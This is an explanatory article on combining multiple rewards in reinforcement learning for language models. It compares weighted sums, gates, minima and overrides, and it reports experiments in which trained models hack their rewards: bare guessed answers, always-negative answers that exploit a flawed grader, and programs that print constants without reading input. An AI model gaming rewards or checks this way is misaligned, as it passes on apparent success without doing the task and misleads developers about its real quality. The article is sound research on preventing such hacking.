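# Gated and weighted-sum reward combinations: what experiments show about reward hacking

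## How rewards are combined and how exploitation is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling responses from it, giving each a score called the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A developer who wants a model to solve mathematics problems might give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever responses earned a 1. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

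One reward seldom covers everything a developer wants. A program should pass its tests and run fast, and a chat reply should be helpful without being dangerous. Developers therefore score several properties, but the training algorithm needs a single number for each response. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes combining the scores as an engineering choice that teams tune for each project, assuming that some setting will work.

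The combined number is a proxy reward, which training optimizes in place of what the designers want. An important property of the combining rule is whether it allows compensation, meaning that a response can make up for failing on one reward by scoring higher on another.

### The combination rules

Let R_P be the primary reward, for the main task, and R_A an auxiliary reward, for a secondary property such as brevity. The weighted sum, also called linear scalarization, multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results:

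R = w_P R_P + w_A R_A

In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who picks weights is also fixing how far a gain on one check compensates for a loss on another, whether or not the developer thought about it that way. With weights of 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.1 on the auxiliary one, for example, a gain of 0.9 on the auxiliary reward exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 on the primary.

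A one-sided gate pays the auxiliary reward only when the primary condition is met, and still pays for primary success alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, gives the general form:

R = R_P + g(R_P) × (R_A1 + R_A2 + …)

Here g is a function that stays near zero when the answer is wrong and rises when it is right. For a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers, the primary reward is F1, a measure of overlap between the answer and the reference answer. The gate g is F1 × sigmoid(F1), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The auxiliary rewards therefore count for nothing at an F1 of 0, for 31% of their value at 0.5 and for 73% at 1. This gate opens gradually, so a half-right answer still earns part of the auxiliary rewards. Penalties inside the bracket shrink in the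 same way as bonuses, so a wrong answer that took forty needless actions is penalized no more than one that took two.

Li and colleagues use a gate of the same family in their method, trust-anchored gating:

R = R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

λ sets the weight of the auxiliary reward, and the division keeps the maximum at 1. With λ = 1, the rule becomes R_P(1 + R_A)/2.

A piecewise override switches from one reward to another when a condition holds. With a safety score R_S, a helpfulness score R_H and a threshold τ, a typical version is:

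R = R_S if R_S < τ, and R = R_H otherwise

Meta used a rule of this type for its Llama 2 chat models. The last two rules take the worst score or multiply all the scores together:

R = min(R_1, R_2, …, R_K)

R = R_1 × R_2 × … × R_K

For yes-or-no rewards, the minimum and the product are the same rule, because both give 1 when every condition holds and 0 otherwise. They differ only on graded scores.

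### An example with yes-or-no rewards

Suppose a response to a math problem earns R_P = 1 if the answer is correct and R_A = 1 if the response is short. The rules score the four possible kinds of response as follows.

| Response | Equal sum, (R_P + R_A)/2 | 0.9R_P + 0.1R_A | Minimum (or product) | Gate, R_P(1 + R_A)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
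| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the equal sum, a short wrong guess and a long correct solution both score 0.5. Guessing is far easier than solving, so short wrong guesses are the easiest way to get that score. The 0.9/0.1 sum gives the long correct solution 0.9, but still gives the short wrong guess 0.1.

Both the minimum and the gate reduce that reward to zero. They differ on the correct long answer, which gets 0 under the minimum and 0.5 under the gate. This matters early in training, when a model may be able to solve a problem only by writing out many steps. Under the minimum, that model gets the same reward as one that wrote a page of nonsense, whereas under the gate it gets 0.5 for the solution and the other 0.5 once it also learns to be brief.

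Under the gate, a correct long answer earns 1/(1 + λ), so a larger λ lowers its reward. Setting λ to 1/9 makes that reward 0.9, and the gate's column then reads 1, 0.9, 0, 0. The 0.9/0.1 sum gives the same rewards except for a wrong short answer, which earns 0.1 instead of 0. Comparing these two rules would therefore isolate the effect of gating. Comparing a gate with an equal sum changes two things at once, because the equal sum also gives the auxiliary reward far more weight.

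### An example with graded scores

Many rewards come from learned models that give a score on a scale. The next table shows three replies with different helpfulness and safety scores, each between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Helpful 0.9, safe 0.2 | Helpful 0.5, safe 0.5 | Helpful 1.0, safe 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 helpfulness + 0.7 safety | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
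| Product | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Override with τ = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The equal sum scores the first reply higher than the second (0.55 against 0.50), although the first reply's safety score is very low. The minimum (0.2 against 0.5) and the product (0.18 against 0.25) both score the second reply higher. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) identify a basic weakness of linear sums, which fail to distinguish a response with one terrible score from one that is slightly weak on everything.

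A developer could respond by giving safety more weight, as in the second row, which puts the balanced reply ahead of the first reply. But the third reply, which is only a little safer than the first, overtakes the balanced reply at 0.51. Different weights would change the point at which this happens but would not remove it.

The product has the same problem in a milder form. It ranks the third reply above the balanced one, 0.30 against 0.25, because multiplying graded scores still lets a high score compensate for a low one. Extra helpfulness does add less reward when safety is low. At a safety score of 0.2, an extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds only 0.02. But only a score of exactly zero prevents compensation completely. The product also requires scores that cannot go negative, since two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward.

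The minimum is the only rule in the table that ranks the balanced reply first in every case. But under this rule, the first reply's helpfulness could fall from 0.9 to 0.2 without lowering its reward, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping the higher helpfulness. The two scores must also use the same scale, because a helpfulness score that runs from 0 to 10 would almost never be the smaller of the two.

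An override depends heavily on its threshold. The third reply exceeds the threshold by only 0.05 and receives its full helpfulness score. A perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 would receive 0.1, less than the 0.2 that the unsafe first reply receives. Whether safe refusals score below unsafe replies in practice depends on how the developers have scaled the two scores.

When scores are graded, the ranking a gate produces can depend on which reward is primary. With helpfulness as the primary reward, R_P(1 + R_A)/2 gives the first reply 0.54 and the second 0.375. With safety as the primary reward, the first reply gets 0.19 and the second still gets 0.375, so the order reverses.

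Maura-Rivero and colleagues still sum the rewards but transform each one first. Above a threshold τ, each further gain counts for less. Below it, the reward becomes β(r − τ), where r is the original score and β is a penalty factor. With τ = 0.5 and β = 2 for safety, and helpfulness left unchanged, the first reply scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the second scores 0.5. Helpfulness can still compensate for poor safety, but below the threshold it takes twice as much helpfulness to offset the same loss of safety.

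### Group standardization and the KL penalty

The numbers in the tables are not yet what the model learns from. Most of the recent experiments on combined rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and asks how each compares with the others. If n responses earn rewards r_1 to r_n, the advantage of response i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

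Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects even with one reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong have a small standard deviation and therefore produce larger advantages.

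When several rewards are combined, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel their weights. For example, all eight sampled responses to a hard problem might be wrong, with two of them short. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the two short responses earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the short responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the long ones get −0.58. With equal weights, the short responses earn 0.5, and the mean and standard deviation are both five times larger, so the advantages stay the same. Li and colleagues show that this holds however small the auxiliary weight is, as long as no response in the group succeeds on the primary reward.

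The weights do matter when the group contains a correct answer. If one of the long answers were correct, it would earn 0.9, the group mean would rise to 0.1375, and the short guesses at 0.1 would fall below it. So the same weighted sum can discourage guessing on easy problems and encourage it on hard ones. A variant called Dr.GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller weight still gives a smaller advantage. When no answer in the group is correct, the short guesses get an advantage of 0.075 under the 0.9/0.1 sum and 0.375 under the equal sum.

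The gate gives all eight wrong answers a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, which is better than learning to guess. This happens more often with conjunctions, because they also give a correct long answer 0. Yamashita and colleagues measured how much this can hinder learning in a toy task, in which a small policy (not a language model) had to fill in a three-branch program that was then tested with 60 yes-or-no checks. They ran five random seeds on each of three versions of the task. With the product of all the checks as the reward, GRPO never reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program within 512,000 samples. With the average of the checks, it reached that level in three of the five seeds on two versions and in one of the five on the third.

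The average failed for a different reason, which was that 59 easy checks compensated for the one that mattered. At 153,600 samples on the third version, programs passed 98% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing that one. Yamashita and colleagues also report that training with the product does work in smaller search spaces, where fully correct programs turn up by chance, so its failure depends on how rare such programs are at the start.

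Many training runs add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the starting model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses from the trained model, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. Training then maximizes:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start counts as log 10, or about 2.3, in that average, and β scales the penalty. The penalty can slow the growth of an odd, previously rare behavior that happens to score well, but it applies equally to a rare behavior that is good.

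### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving true quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward, and unhackable if there are no such policies.

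This standard is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all possible policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Gates and minima therefore cannot make a reward unhackable in general. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether training under a given rule leads to policies that exploit it.

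Definitions also differ on where hacking begins. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This doesn't cover a policy that improves on its starting model but misses most of the improvement training could have brought. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the 0.9/0.1 weighted sum of correctness and brevity. The trained model solved 20% of new problems within four attempts, compared with 14% for the starting model, so there was no hacking by this definition if that success rate stands for true reward. But training on correctness alone reached 48%, with responses averaging 328 tokens (word fragments), compared with 40 under the weighted sum.

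In other cases true quality stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports one from a production system, where the optimizer rewrote a prompt without changing the model's weights. The revised prompt raised the pass rate on a judge model's test of reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system became no more precise at its real task of identifying defects, and no less. A definition that requires true quality to fall would also miss this case.

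### Measuring exploitation

To detect hacking, researchers need a gold score, a separate and more trusted measure of quality that training does not use. Human judgment could provide one, but it is expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense with a method that later studies still use. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as ground truth. This gold model compared pairs of responses to produce 100,000 preference labels. They set aside 10% of the labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

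The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient). Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and fell more slowly.

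Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty in this setup. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have, and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty than without it. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings, so KL penalties could still help elsewhere.

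The gold-model design, as its inventors acknowledge, captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model but ignores any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. The proxies and the gold model were also built on the same GPT-3 architecture, and reward models tend to make similar errors, so a fault shared by a proxy and the gold model would look like real quality.

The most common summary figure from this design is the reward–gold gap, which is the proxy reward minus the gold score. Gao and colleagues interpret it as the extent to which training has exploited the proxy. This interpretation requires a common scale, so they shifted every model's scores to give the starting policy an average of 0 and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's labels.

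Without such steps, the gap can mislead. Wahi gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The gap then equals the constant, yet the proxy ranks every response correctly and there is nothing to exploit. Subtracting the starting model's gap removes a constant offset but does not correct for differences in scale. A proxy that runs from 0 to 10 still produces ten times the change of one that runs from 0 to 1. Wahi advises always reporting the proxy and gold scores separately.

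This problem is acute when a study compares combination rules, because each rule is a different proxy with its own scale. Suppose correctness is the gold score and a model always gives short wrong answers. The equal sum gives it a reward of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. The gate gives it a reward of 0, so the gap is 0, which looks perfect even though the behavior is just as bad.

Held-out task scores avoid the scaling problem because they are in the same units for every rule. Researchers run the trained model on new problems and count successes, often as pass@4, the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts is correct. However, the checker is often the one that supplied the primary reward. Wahi notes that testing on new problems can expose a model that has memorized old ones but doesn't correct a biased judge.

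Researchers can also count how often a model uses a specific exploit. Li and colleagues added a deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one, and measured how often the trained models answered with a negative number. Such a count is easy to interpret and hard to dispute, but it covers only the exploit that the researchers thought to look for and can miss other damage. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on the minimum of correctness and negativity, 3.9% of its answers were negative, close to the 3.6% for training on correctness alone. But its pass@4 was 0.387, compared with 0.481 for correctness alone, because correct answers received no reward on the roughly 95% of problems whose answers were not negative.

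For the same reason, a smaller reward–gold gap is not an improvement if the gold score also falls. Suppose that a model trained on the average of two rewards ends with a proxy reward of 0.80 and a gold score of 0.60, and that the same model trained on the minimum ends with 0.35 and 0.30. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, but the gold score halves. Some of that shrinkage requires no change in the model's behavior, because the minimum of two scores is lower than their average whenever the scores differ.

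## Correctness paired with an easier second reward

Held-out task scores are easiest to compare when both rewards are simple yes-or-no checks. Li and colleagues used such checks to compare many combination rules, training the same models on the same data for the same number of steps under each rule. The primary reward, R_P, was always correctness. A math response had to match the known answer, and a program had to pass all its unit tests. The auxiliary reward, R_A, was one of four synthetic signals.

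| Auxiliary reward | Condition for R_A = 1 | Can a correct response earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Response under 200 tokens | Yes, when a short solution exists |
| Negative answer | Final answer below zero | On about 5% of problems |
| Fast code | Running time under 60 milliseconds | Yes, when a fast program exists |
| Immediate exit | Running time under 3 milliseconds | No |

A developer might want brevity or speed, but the other two rewards represent flaws in a grader. The negative-answer flaw comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden reward hacking by measuring how little of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward.

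The main math runs used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, trained for 500 steps on hard problems and then tested on 1,498 new ones. Responses were limited to 512 tokens. The starting models averaged 479 and 497 tokens per response, so many responses were probably cut off, and only 6.8% and 4.8% of attempts were correct. Li and colleagues measured the limit's effect on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A 512-token limit cut off 92% of its responses and left it with 5% accuracy, compared with 68% under a limit of 8,192 tokens. Correct answers in the main runs were therefore rarer at the start than the models' abilities would suggest, which gave any easy auxiliary reward an early advantage.

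### A model with three actions

To explain why training might favor the easier reward, Li and colleagues analyze a single prompt and a policy that chooses among three actions:

- a_0 earns neither reward.
- a_1, such as a quick guess, always earns R_A and also earns R_P with probability η.
- a_2, such as a full attempt at the problem, earns both rewards with probability η, R_P alone with probability (1 − η)ρ, and otherwise nothing.

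Here η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how often a full attempt succeeds when it does not earn both.

Theorem 1 applies to symmetric rules, which give the same result if the two rewards swap places. The combined reward must also be higher for one success than for none, and no lower for two than for one. Under the theorem, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of a_1 to 1 from any starting policy.

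The expected rewards show why. Writing f(R_P, R_A) for the combined reward, a_1 earns more than a_2 on average by:

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

Suppose η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. A full attempt is then correct 91% of the time and a guess 10% of the time. The guess still earns more under the equal sum, 0.55 against 0.505, because it always earns the half that comes from R_A. If the developer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the guess is worth 0.19 to them and the full attempt 0.83.

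Unsurprisingly, training favors the action with the higher expected reward. The theorem shows that neither dividing by the group's standard deviation nor an early lead for a_2 changes this outcome. In one calculation with these values of η and ρ, the policy began with a 45% chance of a_2 and a 5% chance of a_1. It moved towards a_2 at first, then switched, and reached a 99% chance of a_1 after 10,235 updates.

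The theorem does not cover the 0.9/0.1 sum, which is not symmetric, or the minimum, which pays nothing for a single success.

Theorem 2 concerns the gate R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ). When correctness is the primary reward, GRPO drives the probability of a_2 to 1 from any starting point, for any λ > 0, η < 1 and ρ > 0. The proof relies on the fact that a response that earns only R_A gets a reward of 0, the lowest possible. Its advantage is therefore negative when the rewards in the group differ and zero when they don't.

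Both theorems replace the random updates of real training with their average and hold the success probabilities fixed, so they describe which action the model ends up choosing, not how it gets better at mathematics. The condition on ρ matters because if ρ is 0, the gate gives a_1 and a_2 the same expected reward, and the model ends up choosing whichever was more likely at the start. When ρ is small, the switch to a_2 can be very slow. In one calculation with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95, it took 1.2 million updates.

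### Results on mathematics

The table gives pass@4 on new problems at the end of training. The Lagrangian row shows results for a form of constrained training that adjusts the auxiliary weight during the run to reach a target auxiliary success rate. MO-GRPO standardizes each reward separately before adding them.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
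| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Equal sum with Dr.GRPO | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| 0.9/0.1 sum | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gate, λ = 1 | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

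When the second reward was for brevity, the equal sum reduced both models' responses to about nine tokens, just the answer template and a guessed number. The 4B model guessed correctly 20.7% of the time on a single attempt and 22.0% of the time within four attempts. Since extra attempts hardly helped, the model must have been giving nearly the same answer each time. The gate reached 0.581 with responses averaging 175 tokens, compared with 310 tokens when correctness was the only reward.

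Under the negative-answer reward, models trained on the equal sum gave negative answers almost every time and solved fewer problems than before training. With the gate, negative answers stayed at 3% to 4%, about the same rate as with correctness alone.

The 0.9/0.1 sum is the more demanding comparison because it already weights correctness far more heavily than the second reward. It failed in three of the four settings but reached 0.616 on the 4B model with the negative-answer reward. With that same reward, the minimum did better on the smaller model, reaching 0.387 on the 1.7B model and only 0.051 on the 4B model.

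How far to trust these reversals depends on how much results vary between training runs. Li and colleagues put the noise in their held-out scores at about 0.02 but don't state how many random seeds they trained with. They did, in effect, repeat the equal-sum experiment by testing a soft conjunction, which gives exactly the same advantages as the equal sum when rewards are yes-or-no. Its single-attempt accuracy came within 0.007 of the equal sum's in all four settings. The equal sum's failure therefore seems reproducible, but the 0.9/0.1 sum and the minimum had no such repeat.

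Results from Rubric Dropout give some indirect support for the 4B model's resistance. This method, which ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups, also failed with the negative-answer reward on the 1.7B model but not on the 4B model. The 4B model may have learned to solve problems sooner, leaving fewer groups in which the only reward available was the auxiliary one. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

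The apparent success could also be temporary, since a 4B run that looks safe after 500 steps might fail later. When the 30B model was trained on the equal sum of correctness and negative answers, its accuracy stayed within 2% of the correctness-only model's for most of the run and then fell from about 0.7 to 0.044.

A KL penalty did not solve the problem at either strength tested. With a coefficient of 0.01, the equal sum failed as before, and with a coefficient of 1, the models barely changed during training. Values between these remain untested in this setup.

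### Why the minimum fails too

The minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but it still leaves an incentive to guess because some guesses are right. On the 1.7B model, the bare guesses that training produced were correct 12.5% of the time. Before training, only 0.6% of the model's responses were both correct and short, because nearly all were long. Switching to guesses therefore raised the average reward under the minimum about twentyfold, and the model could do this without learning any mathematics.

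Training on the gate produced a better policy than guessing, even when judged by the minimum. The gate-trained 1.7B model gave correct, short responses 16.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the model trained on the minimum. For the 4B model, the figures were 33.2% and 20.5%. Training on the minimum got stuck because, once nearly every sampled response was a nine-token guess, the groups contained no short worked solutions to reinforce.

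The Lagrangian runs show that this state is hard to leave. Once more than half the responses were short, the auxiliary weight fell to zero within about twenty steps. Training then rewarded only correctness for the rest of each run, but both models still ended with nine-token guesses.

The gate can avoid the trap because it still rewards long correct answers. Under the minimum, a_1 and a_2 in the three-action model both earn the reward with probability η, so training does not favor a full attempt.

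This explanation implies that the minimum should do better when a model already solves many problems briefly, and the Llama results are consistent with that. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B began with single-attempt accuracies of 50% and 55% on an easier set of problems. When trained on the minimum of correctness and brevity, with a 128-token threshold, they kept accuracies of 55% to 62% by working within the limit. They reached 66% and 63% with the gate, and both reached 77% with correctness alone. The equal sum also kept the 8B model in the 55% to 62% range but reduced the 3B model to guessing.

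The negative-answer reward creates a different problem for the minimum. The model learns almost nothing from the roughly 95% of problems with non-negative answers, because no response to them can earn a reward. Always answering with a negative number loses no reward on the remaining 5%, and it isn't penalized on the other problems either. Negative answers rose to 76% on Qwen3-4B, 95% on Llama-3.2-3B and 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-1.7B was the exception, and the results don't explain why.

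### How standardization erases a small weight

The 0.9/0.1 sum fails for another reason, which is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel its weights. The effect is strongest when only one response earns the auxiliary reward. Suppose that all eight responses to a problem are wrong and one of them is short. With an auxiliary weight of w, the short response earns w and the other seven earn 0. Then:

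mean = w/8

standard deviation = √{[(7w/8)² + 7(w/8)²]/8} = w√7/8

advantage of the short response = (w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The weight w cancels, so a short guess that is the only response in its group to earn any reward gets an advantage of 2.65 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. A correct answer gets the same advantage when every other response in its group earns nothing, so GRPO reinforces the two equally strongly. More generally, if K of n responses earn the auxiliary reward and the rest earn nothing, each of the K gets an advantage of √[(n − K)/K].

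Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only if the weight is comparably small. The implementation in *AutoRule* (2025), for instance, adds 10⁻⁹, which is far smaller than any weight a developer would realistically choose.

Several other papers derive the same effect, often while studying penalties on length. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) shows how it depends on the mix of answers in a group. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, standardization turns an auxiliary weight of w into:

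w / √(σ_P² + w²σ_A²)

where σ_P and σ_A are the standard deviations of the primary and auxiliary rewards. Suppose w = 0.1 and half the responses are short, so σ_A = 0.5. If half are also correct, σ_P = 0.5 and the effective weight is about 0.2. If none are correct, σ_P = 0 and the effective weight is 2, ten times as large. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) adds that groups which would otherwise produce no update at all can produce a full-sized one because of a tiny auxiliary reward.

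Groups with no correct answer are common early in training. Qwen3-1.7B starts with an accuracy of 6.8%. If every response had that chance of being correct, 57% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. The true share must be higher, since some problems are much harder than others.

The table gives each model's weighted sum, 0.9R_P + 0.1R_A, calculated from the single-attempt rates that Li and colleagues report for new problems. These scores show whether the weighted sum itself favors the failed models.

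| Setting | Model trained on the 0.9/0.1 sum | Model trained on correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 0.239 | 0.290 |
| 1.7B, negative | 0.124 | 0.283 |
| 4B, brevity | 0.280 | 0.473 |
| 4B, negative | 0.447 | 0.457 |

In the three settings where training on the 0.9/0.1 sum failed, the resulting model scores lower on that sum than a model trained on correctness alone. So the sum gives the better model the higher score, and GRPO failed to maximize it. The equal sum, however, favors the bad behavior on the 1.7B model with the negative-answer reward, where the failed model earns 0.51 under that sum and the correctness-only model earns 0.17.

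A developer can fix the equal sum only by changing the reward, but changing how GRPO computes advantages might be enough to fix the 0.9/0.1 sum. *APR* (2026) takes the second approach by using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that excludes groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Dr.GRPO instead keeps those groups but does not divide by the standard deviation.

### Do smaller weights work in practice?

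The evidence from training is limited. Li and colleagues swept the auxiliary weight from 0.5 down to 0.1 in only one setting, Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward. Smaller weights delayed the failure, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for both the gated reward and correctness alone. They did not train with any weight below 0.1 or try the 0.9/0.1 sum on the Llama models, the 30B model or the programming tasks. All their Dr.GRPO runs used the equal sum.

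They explored smaller weights in the three-action model by calculating the average updates exactly for groups of eight with η = 0. The table shows the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which a_2 still wins. For comparison, the 0.9/0.1 sum has a ratio of 0.11.

| ρ | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% a_2 | GRPO, starting with 60% a_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
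| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A zero means a_1 won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001. With ρ at 0.2 or below, this happened even when the policy started by strongly favoring a_2. Problems in a training set vary widely in difficulty, so under GRPO no single weight would be safe for all of them.

Under Dr.GRPO, a_2 wins whenever the ratio is below ρ, so a ratio of 0.01 would be safe on any problem where a full attempt succeeds more than 1% of the time. The experiments show that the gate beats the 0.9/0.1 sum under standard GRPO, but not that it beats a small weight under Dr.GRPO, which is the most obvious alternative to a gate.

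Removing the division also changes the size of the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages can shrink by about a factor of three in groups of eight. For example, the advantage of a lone correct answer falls from 2.65 to 0.875. A fair comparison would require adjusting the learning rate or training for longer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used smaller weights in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with standard GRPO in groups of 16. Correct answers earned a bonus for brevity, and wrong answers received a separate length term with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and used 5,553 tokens per response.

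| Weight on the length of wrong answers | Final accuracy | Final tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

The run with a weight of 0.01 failed as badly as the run with 0.10, as expected from the cancellation. The rule with a weight of 0, which is a one-sided gate, failed in one of its two runs. The table shows three failures in three runs without a gate and one failure in two runs with one, which is too few runs to establish a difference. The printed formula for these rewards penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, but the paper's text and analysis describe a penalty on long ones.

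In the Qwen brevity results, a 200-token threshold was enough to cause the failure. This contradicts Lee and colleagues, who also argue that yes-or-no length thresholds are safe because the reward does not change smoothly with length. To learn from a threshold, GRPO needs only some responses in a group to fall below it and others above it.

One of the two runs with a weight of 0 failed, which suggests a limitation of gates. Standardization can cancel the auxiliary weight when every response is correct, just as it does when every response is wrong. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) works through this case for a length penalty that applies only to correct answers. If all responses in a group are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, where α is the strength of the penalty, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response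 then has an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, for any α.

In that paper's experiments, standardization caused response length and accuracy to fall sharply together. Without it, penalties from 0.05 to 0.4 gave a gradual trade-off between the two. On a 7B model, a penalty of 0.1 cut responses to MATH problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by about 1%. This is good evidence that removing standardization lets the auxiliary weight control the trade-off again. But the penalty was gated on correctness, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ungated sum would be safe.

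The same cancellation may explain why λ had little effect on the gate in the Qwen experiments. λ changes the advantages only in groups that contain wrong answers, long correct answers and short correct answers together. The 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4.

### Results on code

The programming experiments used 3,741 problems for training and 185 for testing. Each problem included a test with a large input, so that inefficient programs would take noticeably longer to run. The table again gives pass@4.

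| Training reward | 1.7B, fast | 1.7B, exit | 4B, fast | 4B, exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Equal sum with Dr.GRPO | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.391 | 0.075 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.016 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Gate, λ = 1 | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

Every rule that treated the two rewards equally left the model worse than it started. In the examples Li and colleagues print, programs written by the model trained on the equal sum output a constant without reading the input. The gate did about as well as rewarding correctness alone, and its small lead on the 1.7B model is about five problems out of 185.

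The gate's speed gains were modest. Average running time fell from 359 to 307 milliseconds on the 1.7B model and from 486 to 434 on the 4B model. The share of programs that were both correct and faster than the human reference solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5% on the 4B model but fell from 10.3% to 9.9% on the 1.7B model. The equal sum nearly matched the gate on the 4B model, at 20.1%, even though it lost many correct programs overall.

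These results are weaker evidence than the math results for comparing gates with weighted sums, because every alternative to the gate gave the two rewards equal importance.

### What the gate costs

The gate did not measurably reduce accuracy when correct responses could almost never earn the auxiliary reward, because gated training then amounts to training on correctness alone. It did reduce accuracy when the auxiliary reward was for brevity. The next table shows single-attempt accuracy, where the loss is clearer than in pass@4.

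| Model | Correctness only | Gate with brevity | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.0% | 28.2% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 43.8% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.8% | 66.3% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.6% | 65.7% | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 62.7% | 13.9 |

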